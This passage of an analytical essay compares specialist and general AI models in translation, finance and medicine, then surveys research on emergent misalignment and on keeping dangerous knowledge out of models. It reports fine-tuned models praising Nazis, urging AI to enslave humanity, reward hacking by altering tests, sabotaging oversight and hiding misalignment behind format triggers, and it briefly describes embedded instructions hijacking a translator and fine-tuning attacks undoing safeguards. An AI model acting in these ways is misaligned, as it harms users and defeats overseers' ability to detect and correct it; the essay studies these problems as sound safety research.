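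Unbabel, a translation company, also started from general models when it built Tower+, but it tried to improve their translation without losing their ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation. In the 2025 contest, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 57.4 in Icelandic, ahead of Claude 4 (47.8) and the 72-billion-parameter version (46.3). In Ukrainian it scored 84.2, level with a general model 12 times its size. It was much weaker in Italian, scoring 61.2 to Gemini's 79.4. The organizers gave every model the same generic prompt, which may have put Tower+ at a disadvantage.

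Small specialist models make economic sense because the strongest general model, Gemini, was expensive to run. Translating the main test set with it cost about $250, mostly because it wrote long chains of reasoning before answering. GPT-4.1 cost about $32, and a general model with roughly as many parameters as Shy-hunyuan-MT cost about $2. Drexler was right to expect pressure for efficiency, but developers respond by specializing general models, so they still depend on the broad training he hoped to make less necessary.

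Specialization can also make translation worse. Cohere's Command A, a general model with 111 billion parameters, scored 74.0 in Egyptian Arabic, while CommandA-WMT, a version trained further for the contest, scored 34.6. In Czech, however, the further training raised the score from 76.4 to 82.6. Shy-hunyuan-MT and Algharb each scored only 3.2 in Egyptian Arabic, although the automatic ranking had put them first and third.

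Many systems had produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect. Kocmi and colleagues point out that much automatic scoring software ignores which language or dialect the customer requested. Training a model against such scores does little to reward the right dialect. This is the most likely explanation for the specialists' collapse, though nobody has tested it directly. The three evaluators for Egyptian Arabic agreed closely, so careless marking probably doesn't explain the collapse.

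Drexler had expected optimization to remove skills that a task does not need. Here, further training appears to have weakened a skill that customers did need, because the score used in training described the job poorly. This is a problem for his idea that training can define the task implicitly, and a fuller specification would at least have included the dialect.

The 2026 contest includes a related experiment, a task on shrinking translation models (Gowda, 2026). Teams in one group all compress the same general model, while teams in another may choose any original model with fewer than 20 billion parameters. The organizers want to learn whether choosing a suitable model and specializing it balances quality and cost better than compressing a common base.

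### Whether the job is still bounded

In one respect, translation by a general model remains as bounded as Drexler thought. The model receives a text, translates it and stops. If it fails, the customer gets a poor translation.

The failures in the 2025 contest were mostly of this kind. Some models copied long stretches of the English source, while others wrote in Swahili instead of Maasai or mixed Hindi into their Marathi. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, and when the task called for Cyrillic, one specialist model made from Gemma 3 wrote 96% of its words in Latin script, compared with 22% for the corresponding general Gemma model. Such errors are a nuisance, and a customer who cannot read the target language may not notice them, but they do not suggest a system pursuing some larger aim. Drexler's later phrase "flawed, but bounded" describes them well.

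The instructions have changed more than the output. In Google's 2016 system, the translation can be written as

y = f(θ, ℓ, x)

where θ again stands for the weights, x is the sentence and ℓ the marker for the target language. The marker came from a short fixed list, and all it could do was select a language. A general model instead receives a request in ordinary words together with the text to translate. Both are language, and the model has to work out which words are instructions and which are material.

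This creates a problem that the older system hardly had. Suppose a customer asks for a translation of an email that ends with a question. The model should translate the question, but a general model could answer it instead. The email might even contain an instruction to ignore the translation request. A network trained only on pairs of equivalent sentences has no comparable tendency to act on questions and instructions in its input. A general model has been trained to do so for good reasons, and its developer has to train it further, or design the product around it, so that it only translates the ones in the customer's text.

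Engineers can add some protection from outside the model by clearly separating the customer's text from the instructions and checking that the answer is in the requested language and about the expected length. These checks can be crude. The software Kocmi and colleagues used to identify the language of each output often mistook Serbian in Latin script for Croatian or Bosnian. But a translation service needs no access to email, payments or other programs, so a company can restrict what the model can do even when it cannot be sure how the model will interpret a text.

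Translation is also becoming a less fixed task. In 2025 the organizers provided screenshots of social media posts and the original audio of speeches, because layout and tone of voice can affect meaning. For WMT26 (2026), they considered testing whether systems could choose a formal or informal voice, follow a glossary, preserve the structure of a web page or data file, and reproduce a writer's drawn-out spellings and emphatic punctuation. Each WMT26 sample comes with additional instructions, and failing to follow them counts as an error.

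A company that translates its website needs the links to keep working, and a lawyer may need the same term in every clause. A system that can follow any reasonable instruction about a translation needs much of the ability that makes a model general. Its job still ends when it returns the text, but the system no longer looks much like a fixed function from one string to another.

The 2026 conference takes place in Budapest on 28 and 29 October. Its results will not settle how the newest closed models compare with specialists, because the organizers' own tests of language models will concentrate on those with open weights, as Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task*. He also promised that people would evaluate every entry, which should make it harder for a system to gain a place by being optimized for the scoring software.

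None of these contests tests Drexler's stronger claim, that abilities far from the task will be absent. The evaluators judged translations and did not ask Algharb to write a program or explain a chemical reaction. Gemini clearly has such abilities, since Google sells the same model for programming and many other uses. When a customer asks it to translate a menu, only its training, the request and the limits that the company places around the product keep it from using them.

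## BloombergGPT and the cost of training a specialist from scratch

Almost every outside team in the 2025 translation contest started from someone else's general model. Two years earlier, Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, had trained its own language model for finance from scratch. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes the data, hardware and training run in enough detail to work out what it costs to train such a specialist.

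### What Bloomberg built

Bloomberg had good reasons to train its own model. Its analysts had collected financial documents for forty years, and most of its language software did financial work, such as judging whether a news story was good or bad for a company. Other researchers had trained small models entirely on scientific or medical text and beaten much larger general models in those fields. But Bloomberg also had plenty of ordinary language tasks, so Wu and colleagues used about 51% financial text and took the rest from general sources such as web pages, books, computer code and Wikipedia.

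About four fifths of the financial text came from websites that Bloomberg picked as relevant to finance. Company filings made up 2% of the whole collection, and Bloomberg's own news and analysis less than 1%. Another developer could have gathered much of this material without Bloomberg's archives.

BloombergGPT had 50.6 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Training took 2.36 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 53 days on 512 processors. That much computation is more than 200 times Drexler's estimate for a translation system, and would have taken the $150,000 machine in his example about seven and a half years at full speed. *FinGPT* (2023) put the price of the computing time at $2.67 million. Bloomberg had budgeted for twice as many processor hours, partly to allow for failures and restarts.

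The supply of financial text limited training more than the budget did. Under a common rule for matching data to computation, Bloomberg's budget would have covered training on about 1.1 trillion tokens, but it had only about 700 billion. It could have added more general text, but Wu and colleagues did not want finance to fall below half of the training data.

### How it compared with GPT-4

Wu and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with three general models they could run themselves, and BloombergGPT won by wide margins on financial tasks. They published in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, gave OpenAI's models several of the same tests.

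The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the result for the best small model that researchers had trained on labelled examples of that task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small task-specific model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
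| Finding names in loan agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Finding relations between named entities | no score | 46.9 | 56.3 |
| Answering a chain of questions about company accounts | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT in four of five direct comparisons, with leads of more than 30 points on both financial news sentiment and questions about company accounts. Li and colleagues took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper because the model was private. Their headline classification test used six categories and Bloomberg's used nine, so the small gap on that test means little.

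Financial training did help on the questions about company accounts, where BLOOM, a general model with more than three times as many parameters as BloombergGPT, scored only 36.3. But GPT-4's advantages, which Li and colleagues thought might be due to its size, helped more than financial training did. The financial text seems not to have helped with finding names, since the general model GPT-NeoX scored 61.0 with a third of BloombergGPT's training computation.

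The small models are better evidence for specialization than BloombergGPT is. Most were versions of BERT or similar networks, which developers had pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned. The one that found names in loan agreements used an older statistical method and had learned from similar agreements. When researchers trained the same method on general text instead, its score fell from 82.7 to 17.2. Finding these names is a very small part of Drexler's task-space, and the specialized model beat every large model at it. BloombergGPT was broader than the small models but did worse on fixed tasks, and it did worse than GPT-4 on harder questions.

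Later work in finance shows a similar division. According to *InvestPhilBench* (2026), adapting a model to finance greatly improves its ability to classify text, judge sentiment and find names, but does not close the gap with leading general models on complex reasoning. The adapted models in its pilot tests were smaller than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so size may explain part of the gap. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) argues that general models still need adaptation before companies can use them for real financial work. The two positions are compatible, because adapting a general model is much cheaper than training a new one.

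In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025), researchers continued training two small models on 400 million tokens of company filings, and the models became better at predicting such filings. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, adapting the larger one, with 3 billion parameters, took about one thirty-thousandth of BloombergGPT's computation. Better prediction does not guarantee better financial analysis. Drexler expected specialized systems to lose unrelated skills, but these models' performance on general text barely changed.

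### Medical models and the models they came from

BloombergGPT and GPT-4 differ in size, data and training methods, so their scores cannot show how much the financial text contributed. The effect of specialist text is easier to isolate in medicine, because many medical models are general models that developers trained further on medical papers, and researchers can compare the two versions. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for ten language models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

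Small changes to a prompt's layout can alter a model's score, so a developer who finds the best layout for a new model and reuses it for the old one will exaggerate the improvement. Jeong and colleagues therefore searched for the best prompt for each model separately, choosing from as many as 110 combinations of layout and worked examples. They counted a win only when the difference was statistically significant.

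With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.4% of the comparisons on medical knowledge, tied 49.4% and lost 38.2%. On questions about hospital notes, they won 26.7% and lost 56.7%. Some of these losses came from badly formatted answers. When the researchers restricted every model's output to one of the listed letters, losses on the knowledge questions fell to 14.6%, but wins did not rise. Fine-tuning both the medical and the general models on each test gave the medical models an average lead of 1.6% on knowledge questions and no reliable lead on hospital notes. The general models may already have been trained on much of the same medical literature.

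Recent medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi et al., 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and ranked them by win rate, a weighted average of how often each model beat the others. On tasks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma 27B had a win rate of 0.502, compared with 0.461 for Gemma 3 27B, the general model Google built it from. The smaller MedGemma models improved on their base by slightly more.

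But the gains can be short-lived. Baichuan-M2, a medical model built on Qwen 2.5, comfortably beat its base on the checkable tasks but narrowly lost to a general model from the next Qwen generation. It stayed ahead on open-ended questions. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Two medical models beat their bases by about 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, which had no medical tuning, had the best average. A hospital that pays for a specialist model may find that next year's general model works as well.

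Further training can also make a model worse. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of Llama 3.1 was worse at interpreting medical jargon than the general version and more overconfident about specialist terms. Its medical training seemed to have changed the emphasis on knowledge the model already had. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites earlier work in which extra pretraining made a model worse at predicting even text from the field it was meant to learn. The effect depends largely on the quality of the new text and on what the model has already learned.

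A cheaper alternative is to leave the model alone and give it relevant documents with each question. In *MedMeta* (2026), where models had to draw conclusions from medical studies, MedGemma beat Gemma when both relied on memory, but the difference largely disappeared once they could read source material. However, in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) found that MedGemma 4B answered 53.3% of questions on a medical licensing exam correctly, 6.8 percentage points more than Gemma, and that looking up text did not significantly help either model. The results probably differ because Buskila's system looked up explanations written for other exam questions, which often won't contain the fact a new question needs.

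### Where domain training still pays

The strongest case for training a specialist comes from hospital administration. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of patient records from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and 627 billion tokens from the internet, as described in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. They then tested whether models could predict outcomes such as whether a patient would return within 30 days, how long a stay would last, or whether an insurer would refuse to pay.

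Without task-specific training, general and specialized models both did poorly on four of the five tasks, scoring from 36.6% to 71.7% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. After fine-tuning, a Lang1 model with 1 billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75%. It also worked on data from another health system.

This extends an older result from *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023), which compared 12 models on three tasks and found that small models pretrained on clinical notes matched or beat much larger general ones. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and fragments, and hospitals keep them private, so general developers can rarely train on them. Jeong and colleagues' medical models were trained mostly on published papers, which look very different from hospital notes and are easy for general developers to obtain.

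Specialist text can also be scarce in a particular language. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, assembled a collection of German medical text and used it to train existing models with 7 billion parameters. The adapted models based on Qwen won against a general model with 24 billion parameters about 3.5 times as often as they had before the training. The training also made them wordier and more likely to mix languages.

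Small models are cheap to train, too. Training a 1-billion-parameter model once through all of Lang1's text would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or roughly $48,000 at BloombergGPT's cost per FLOP. A hospital might reasonably pay that for a modest gain in accuracy. But nearly nine tenths of Lang1's text came from the internet, so even a specialist that needed its own pretraining was trained mostly on general text.

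### When a shared model is cheaper

Suppose a company wants to automate n tasks. Training a separate model for each costs c per task. Alternatively, it can spend F on one shared model and then a on adapting it to each task. The totals are

separate models: nc

shared model: F + na

and they are equal when

n = F / (c − a)

provided that adaptation is cheaper than training from scratch. For any larger number of tasks, the shared model costs less. This is the earlier condition for shared training, with F in place of P and the same costs for every task.

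Barnett used made-up figures, in billions of dollars, to show how strong the effect could be. He set the cost of a separate model for each task (c) at 1,000, the fixed cost of a shared model (F) at 999, and the shared model's additional cost per task (a) at 1. The two approaches then cost the same for one task, but for ten tasks the separate models cost 10,000 and the shared model costs 1,009. With sharing, the average cost per task over n tasks is F/n + a, which falls from 1,000 for one task to about 101 for ten and 11 for a hundred.

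The example assumes that nearly everything a specialist must learn is also useful for the other tasks. The result changes if specialists are cheap. At BloombergGPT's cost per FLOP, the 10²⁵ FLOP training runs Barnett wrote about would cost about $113 million each. Even if adapting it were free, a model of that size would have to replace about 42 models like BloombergGPT to pay for itself. But this assumes BloombergGPT is an adequate substitute, and GPT-4 was better at most of the tasks. To match GPT-4 from scratch, Bloomberg might have had to spend far more, much of it on teaching its model general language and reasoning. In that case, c would be closer to F, as Barnett supposed.

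Bloomberg did not have to pay F to use a general model, either. Once OpenAI has trained one, a customer compares the cost of training its own model with the cost of adapting OpenAI's plus the access fee. Adaptation can then be the better choice even for a single task. Some customers still have reasons to refuse, such as a hospital's concern about sending patient data to another company.

The formula leaves out the cost of running the models, which is lower for small ones, and it treats training as a one-time cost. FinGPT points out that a financial model soon goes out of date, so its owner has to keep paying for new training. The developer of a shared model has to do the same, but it can spread the cost over many more customers.

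The most important assumption is that knowledge transfers. Suppose adaptation works for only a fraction p of the tasks, and the others still need their own models. The shared approach then costs

F + n[pa + (1 − p)c]

and breaks even at n = F / [p(c − a)]. With Barnett's figures and p = 0.1, that takes only ten tasks, so the shared model can still be worth building. But for a thousand tasks the total is about 901,000, compared with 1,000,000 for separate models and 1,999 if transfer always works. A company may have good reason to train a shared model long before that model can make most automation cheap.

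### How suddenly automation arrives

The same costs explain the fast transition that Barnett thought possible. With separate models, a task is worth automating only if it is worth more than c. With a shared model, nobody can automate any task until somebody pays F, but after that every task worth more than a is worth automating.

The finance tests give some support to the idea that many tasks improve together. GPT-4 beat ChatGPT on nearly every one, and OpenAI built neither model specifically for finance. But the gains were uneven. The score for questions about company accounts rose from 59.9 to 76.5, while the best score for judging the sentiment of tweets about shares rose by only two points, to 72. On the hospital predictions, large general models were still of little use without local examples to learn from, although they did well on medical exams.

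Adapting a model also requires people to collect examples, test the system, connect it to other software and persuade others to rely on it, and each bank or hospital has to do much of this for itself. Barnett's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about what AI can do than about how quickly organizations put it to use. A new general model could make hundreds of tasks feasible in the same month, but companies might still take years to automate them.

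### Who can pay the fixed cost

High fixed costs also affect how many companies can develop general models. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards a natural monopoly, where one company can serve all customers more cheaply than two. If two developers each train a shared model and divide the tasks between them, the total cost rises from F + na to 2F + na, or from 1,009 to 2,008 for Barnett's ten tasks. Early entrants also have an advantage, and skilled staff, data and computing power are all scarce.

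Vipra and Korinek worried that a dominant developer could extend its power into the products that other companies build on its model, and that a fault in the model could affect all of those products. They wanted regulators to keep the market open to new entrants and, if only a few developers remained, to treat them somewhat like public utilities. They also saw a possible benefit, since a company without close rivals would face less pressure to release a model before it was safe.

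They expected fierce competition among models behind the frontier, many of them free to download, whereas Barnett had expected developers with a hundred times less computation than the leaders to have almost no customers.

Warner and colleagues' rankings give a partial test of both views, at least in medicine. On the tasks with checkable answers, the top five places went to models from four companies (Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic), so the market is concentrated but not a monopoly. It is wasteful for several companies to train similar models, as the natural-monopoly argument shows, but they may keep doing so while investors are willing to pay for a chance at so large a market. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that OpenAI and Anthropic had backing from much larger technology companies.

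Models with downloadable weights were close behind. The best of them, GLM 4.7, had a win rate of 0.620, against 0.624 for GPT-5.2 and 0.663 for the leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Seven of the top twelve entries had downloadable weights. The gap was wider on open-ended questions, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.639 and the best downloadable model, Baichuan-M3, scored 0.568. Baichuan-M3, a medical specialist, finished ahead of the general models from Google and Anthropic.

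These results count against a strong form of Barnett's claim, though they measure ability, not sales. The leading companies mostly do not publish how much computation they use, so it is hard to tell which competitors use a hundred times less. The rankings also stop at GPT-5.2, and OpenAI was already running GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026. A free model can also be expensive to use. GLM 4.7 wrote more than five times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 on the checkable tasks, and Warner and colleagues estimated that it cost more per question than the cheapest leading closed model.

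Developers that trail the frontier can also supply the base models for other people's specialists. Algharb, the translation system that beat Gemini in Chinese, was built on Qwen. The six medical models that Warner and colleagues tested came from just three families of general models: Gemma, Qwen and Ling.

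## The insecure-code experiment and whether an adapted model is bounded

A company that adapts Qwen or Gemma for a narrow job gets a model that still holds most of what the original learned. Drexler's case for AI services depends on their being bounded, so it matters whether an adapted model is bounded. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o on one narrow task, writing insecure code, also changed its answers to questions unrelated to code.

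### Five kinds of bound

A service can be bounded in several ways. It may have limited time and resources, so it stops after a certain amount of work. It may have limited inputs and outputs, like a translator that receives and returns only text. It may have limited knowledge, or limited competence at using that knowledge. Or its behavior may be bounded, so it keeps to its task even when it could do something else.

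In the systems Drexler knew in 2019, these limits mostly came together. A small network trained only on pairs of sentences had no tools and no ability to plan a route, so the worst it could do was translate badly. In a foundation model the limits come apart. A prompt changes only the context c in the earlier formula y = f(θ, c). Fine-tuning changes the weights by some amount Δ:

y = f(θ + Δ, c)

The developer's training examples push Δ towards good outputs in contexts like those in the examples. But the same Δ applies in every other context, and the examples provide little information about what it should do there.

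| Kind of bound | What a prompt can do | What fine-tuning can do | What can set a firmer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and resources | Request a short answer | Make short answers more likely | Software that stops the model |
| Inputs and outputs | Supply the input and request a format | Make that format more likely | Software that controls what goes in and out |
| Knowledge | Add facts for one job | Add facts and make others harder to reach | The choice of pretraining data |
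| Competence | Select among existing skills | Strengthen some skills and weaken others | The model's size and original training, but only roughly |
| Behavior | Request it | Change the model's tendencies | No known method |

Neither a prompt nor fine-tuning can guarantee a limit on running time or access to other software. Both are also poor at removing knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities. Abilities that seem to be gone return after a little further training.

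### Six thousand examples of insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant did not warn them about the flaws.

The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck and what it would do if it ruled the world. They also offered to grant it one wish and asked which historical figures it would invite to a dinner party.

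*Nature* published the work in January 2026. Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, gives the main figures. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, which the original GPT-4o rarely did. It also gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it answered that AI should enslave humanity. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

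Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. They also found it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model that Alibaba built for programming. The researchers chose questions that left plenty of room for bad answers, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often an ordinary user would get one.

They also trained two control models, one on secure answers to coding requests and the other on examples in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes, such as a computer security class. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that neither control showed the same broad misalignment.

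The secure-code control makes it unlikely that training on thousands of coding examples was enough to weaken GPT-4o's safety training. The educational control rules out the flawed code alone as the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the two insecure datasets contain nearly identical text but differ in implied intent. The model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly insert a flaw into a user's program.

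The educational control no longer looks as free of misalignment as it did in 2025. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational examples and found substantial misalignment when the test questions included a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The harmless framing had apparently confined the misalignment to certain contexts without preventing the model from learning it.

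### Characters learned in pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and looked for its cause inside the model. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Bad advice in any one of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, and good advice did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

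Emergent misalignment was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so it is more than the loss of a habit of refusing. It also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers. A score carries much less information than an example of a bad answer, so they suspected that training was drawing on something already in the model. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

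The researchers examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 whose activity on the test questions had increased most. They then strengthened each of these in the original model. The most influential feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

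This fits Janus's picture of a network that can continue the words of many different characters. The chance of an answer y in context c is then roughly

P(y | c) = Σ P(p | c) P(y | p, c)

where the sum runs over the characters p that the model might play. Suppose a malicious programmer would write insecure code 90% of the time and a helpful one 5% of the time. Each insecure example then favors the malicious character by 18 to 1. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, three examples raise them to about 6 to 1. But if a teacher has asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, and the odds hardly change. These numbers are invented, and training does not explicitly calculate such odds. They do show how the same code could have different effects in the main experiment and the educational control.

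A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. *Follow the Gradient* describes researchers' argument that broad misalignment is the more stable solution and fits the training examples with less error. Other experiments support the idea that the relevant characters exist before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

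*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports the most direct test. The researchers identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning, then suppressed activity along those directions while training the model on bad examples. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding the same activity to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misalignment of up to 45.4%.

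If this account is right, a translator made from a general model inherits the potential for emergent misalignment, because the shared model already contains a villain character that further training can bring out. Google's 2016 translation network had learned only from sentence pairs and probably contained no such character.

### How far the effect spreads

The effect varies across questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. They tested the fine-tuned models on 822 questions that people had asked chatbots, selecting questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each question, they measured the distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the original model's internal activity on that question and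 its average activity on the training examples.

Models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training examples. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. The correlation is weaker for individual questions, because Li and colleagues averaged neighboring questions in groups and chose the part of each network that gave the best result. Even so, before a model was fine-tuned, they could predict a good deal about which questions it would later answer harmfully.

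They also reformatted some of the training data. Bad medical advice, for example, caused much less misalignment when it was written as computer code, although its content was unchanged. Changes of this kind cut the effect by 52.5% on average. This may explain why the original insecure-code data has a weaker effect than bad advice, since the test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks.

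Li and colleagues regard these results as evidence against the persona account. Models that were only prompted to be evil did not tend to behave better as questions moved further from the training data. The researchers also compared the internal changes that different datasets produced. In one model, the change from bad medical advice closely resembled the change from bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but was almost unrelated to the change from insecure code (−0.04).

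This counts strongly against a simple switch from a good character to a bad one. It is less of a problem for the formula above, in which the choice of character depends on the context. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that the cause is still unsettled, partly because researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods. It adds that models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to seek control or violate privacy, while those fine-tuned on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations.

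The basic result has held up well. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%. Other researchers have produced the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters. But it doesn't appear every time. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models that were trained on bad advice mixed with ordinary conversations. Only one became significantly misaligned, at 18%, and the researchers concluded that the conversations had suppressed the effect in the others.

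### Realistic training and hidden misalignment

Developers do not usually train a model only on thousands of bad examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports the objection that such narrow training does not realistically represent the full training process, and that researchers should mix in harmless data.

A more realistic danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score by cheating. For example, a model might alter the tests that check its program so that a faulty program passes. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks, it gave no misaligned answers on their main test. But it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight, and its "toxic persona" feature became more active.

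In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to reward hack became more broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, it still misbehaved in some contexts after further training on human feedback. This matters for adapted services because companies increasingly train models on tasks that are scored automatically. A flawed score is an ordinary engineering mistake and, as the translation contests showed, an easy one to make.

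Wang and colleagues found that training their insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on good health advice worked almost as well. On a wider set of tests, however, some bad behavior remained above its original level even after longer training.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious weakness in this remedy. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. The models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt told them to format their reply as Python text, which resembled the insecure code they had been trained on.

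Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. With the Python format, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure.

The researchers also built a dataset of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. After training on a version with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

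Anthropic has used another remedy, inoculation prompting, in training its own models. The developer adds a statement to the training prompts permitting the bad behavior, such as telling the model it may cheat on a coding task. The model is then less likely to associate cheating with a malicious character. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but that using the added statement in later prompts could trigger it. Harmless statements of a similar form could also trigger it, including some with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included written reasoning. Both conditions are closer to Anthropic's training than the main experiments were.

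All three remedies reduce the harm, so developers have good reason to use them, but they also make the remaining problem harder to find with general safety tests. An adapted model is mostly used in contexts that resemble its fine-tuning data, which is where both Li and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues found the most trouble. Testers should therefore start with tasks close to the model's intended use and vary the details. This lends some support to Drexler's argument that a specific purpose makes a product easier to test.

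### Keeping knowledge out of a model

Fine-tuning comes too late to set a firm limit on what a model knows, but a developer can act earlier by choosing its training data. Drexler wrote in 2019 that information missing from a system's inputs, "in both training and use", would also be missing from its outputs. A system could infer some things it had not been told, but it could not reconstruct an encyclopedia article from physics data that contained no language.

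O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data. For safety, they used a public set of questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The questions cover topics such as virology and genetic engineering that experts consider related to the danger but harmless in themselves.

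Their filter works in two stages. Software first keeps every document that contains fewer than two of the words on a list taken from about 24,000 scientific papers. This clears more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small language model then classifies the rest as documents to keep or remove. Running it took 0.83% as much computation as training the main model. At BloombergGPT's cost per FLOP, training one of these models would cost about $260,000, and the second stage of filtering would add about $2,000.

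The researchers also tried removing everything the word list caught, which was simpler but discarded 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In the final phase of training, the two stages together removed 4.96% of the documents, while the word list alone removed 9.36%. The researchers saw no decline in abilities unrelated to biology. But a filter this broad also removes useful science, and standard tests might not reveal everything a model loses.

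Measuring ignorance was difficult. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, when random guessing should score 25%. So O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

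The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models still resisted, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had usually undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous topics. This matters for adapted services because a customer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless job could accidentally remove a safeguard of that kind.

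The attack still used less than 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer, but they think finding good data would be harder. The public question sets and papers, which covered other dangerous subjects as well as biology, cost more than $200,000 to prepare. An attacker might instead use another source, such as the outputs of an unfiltered model.

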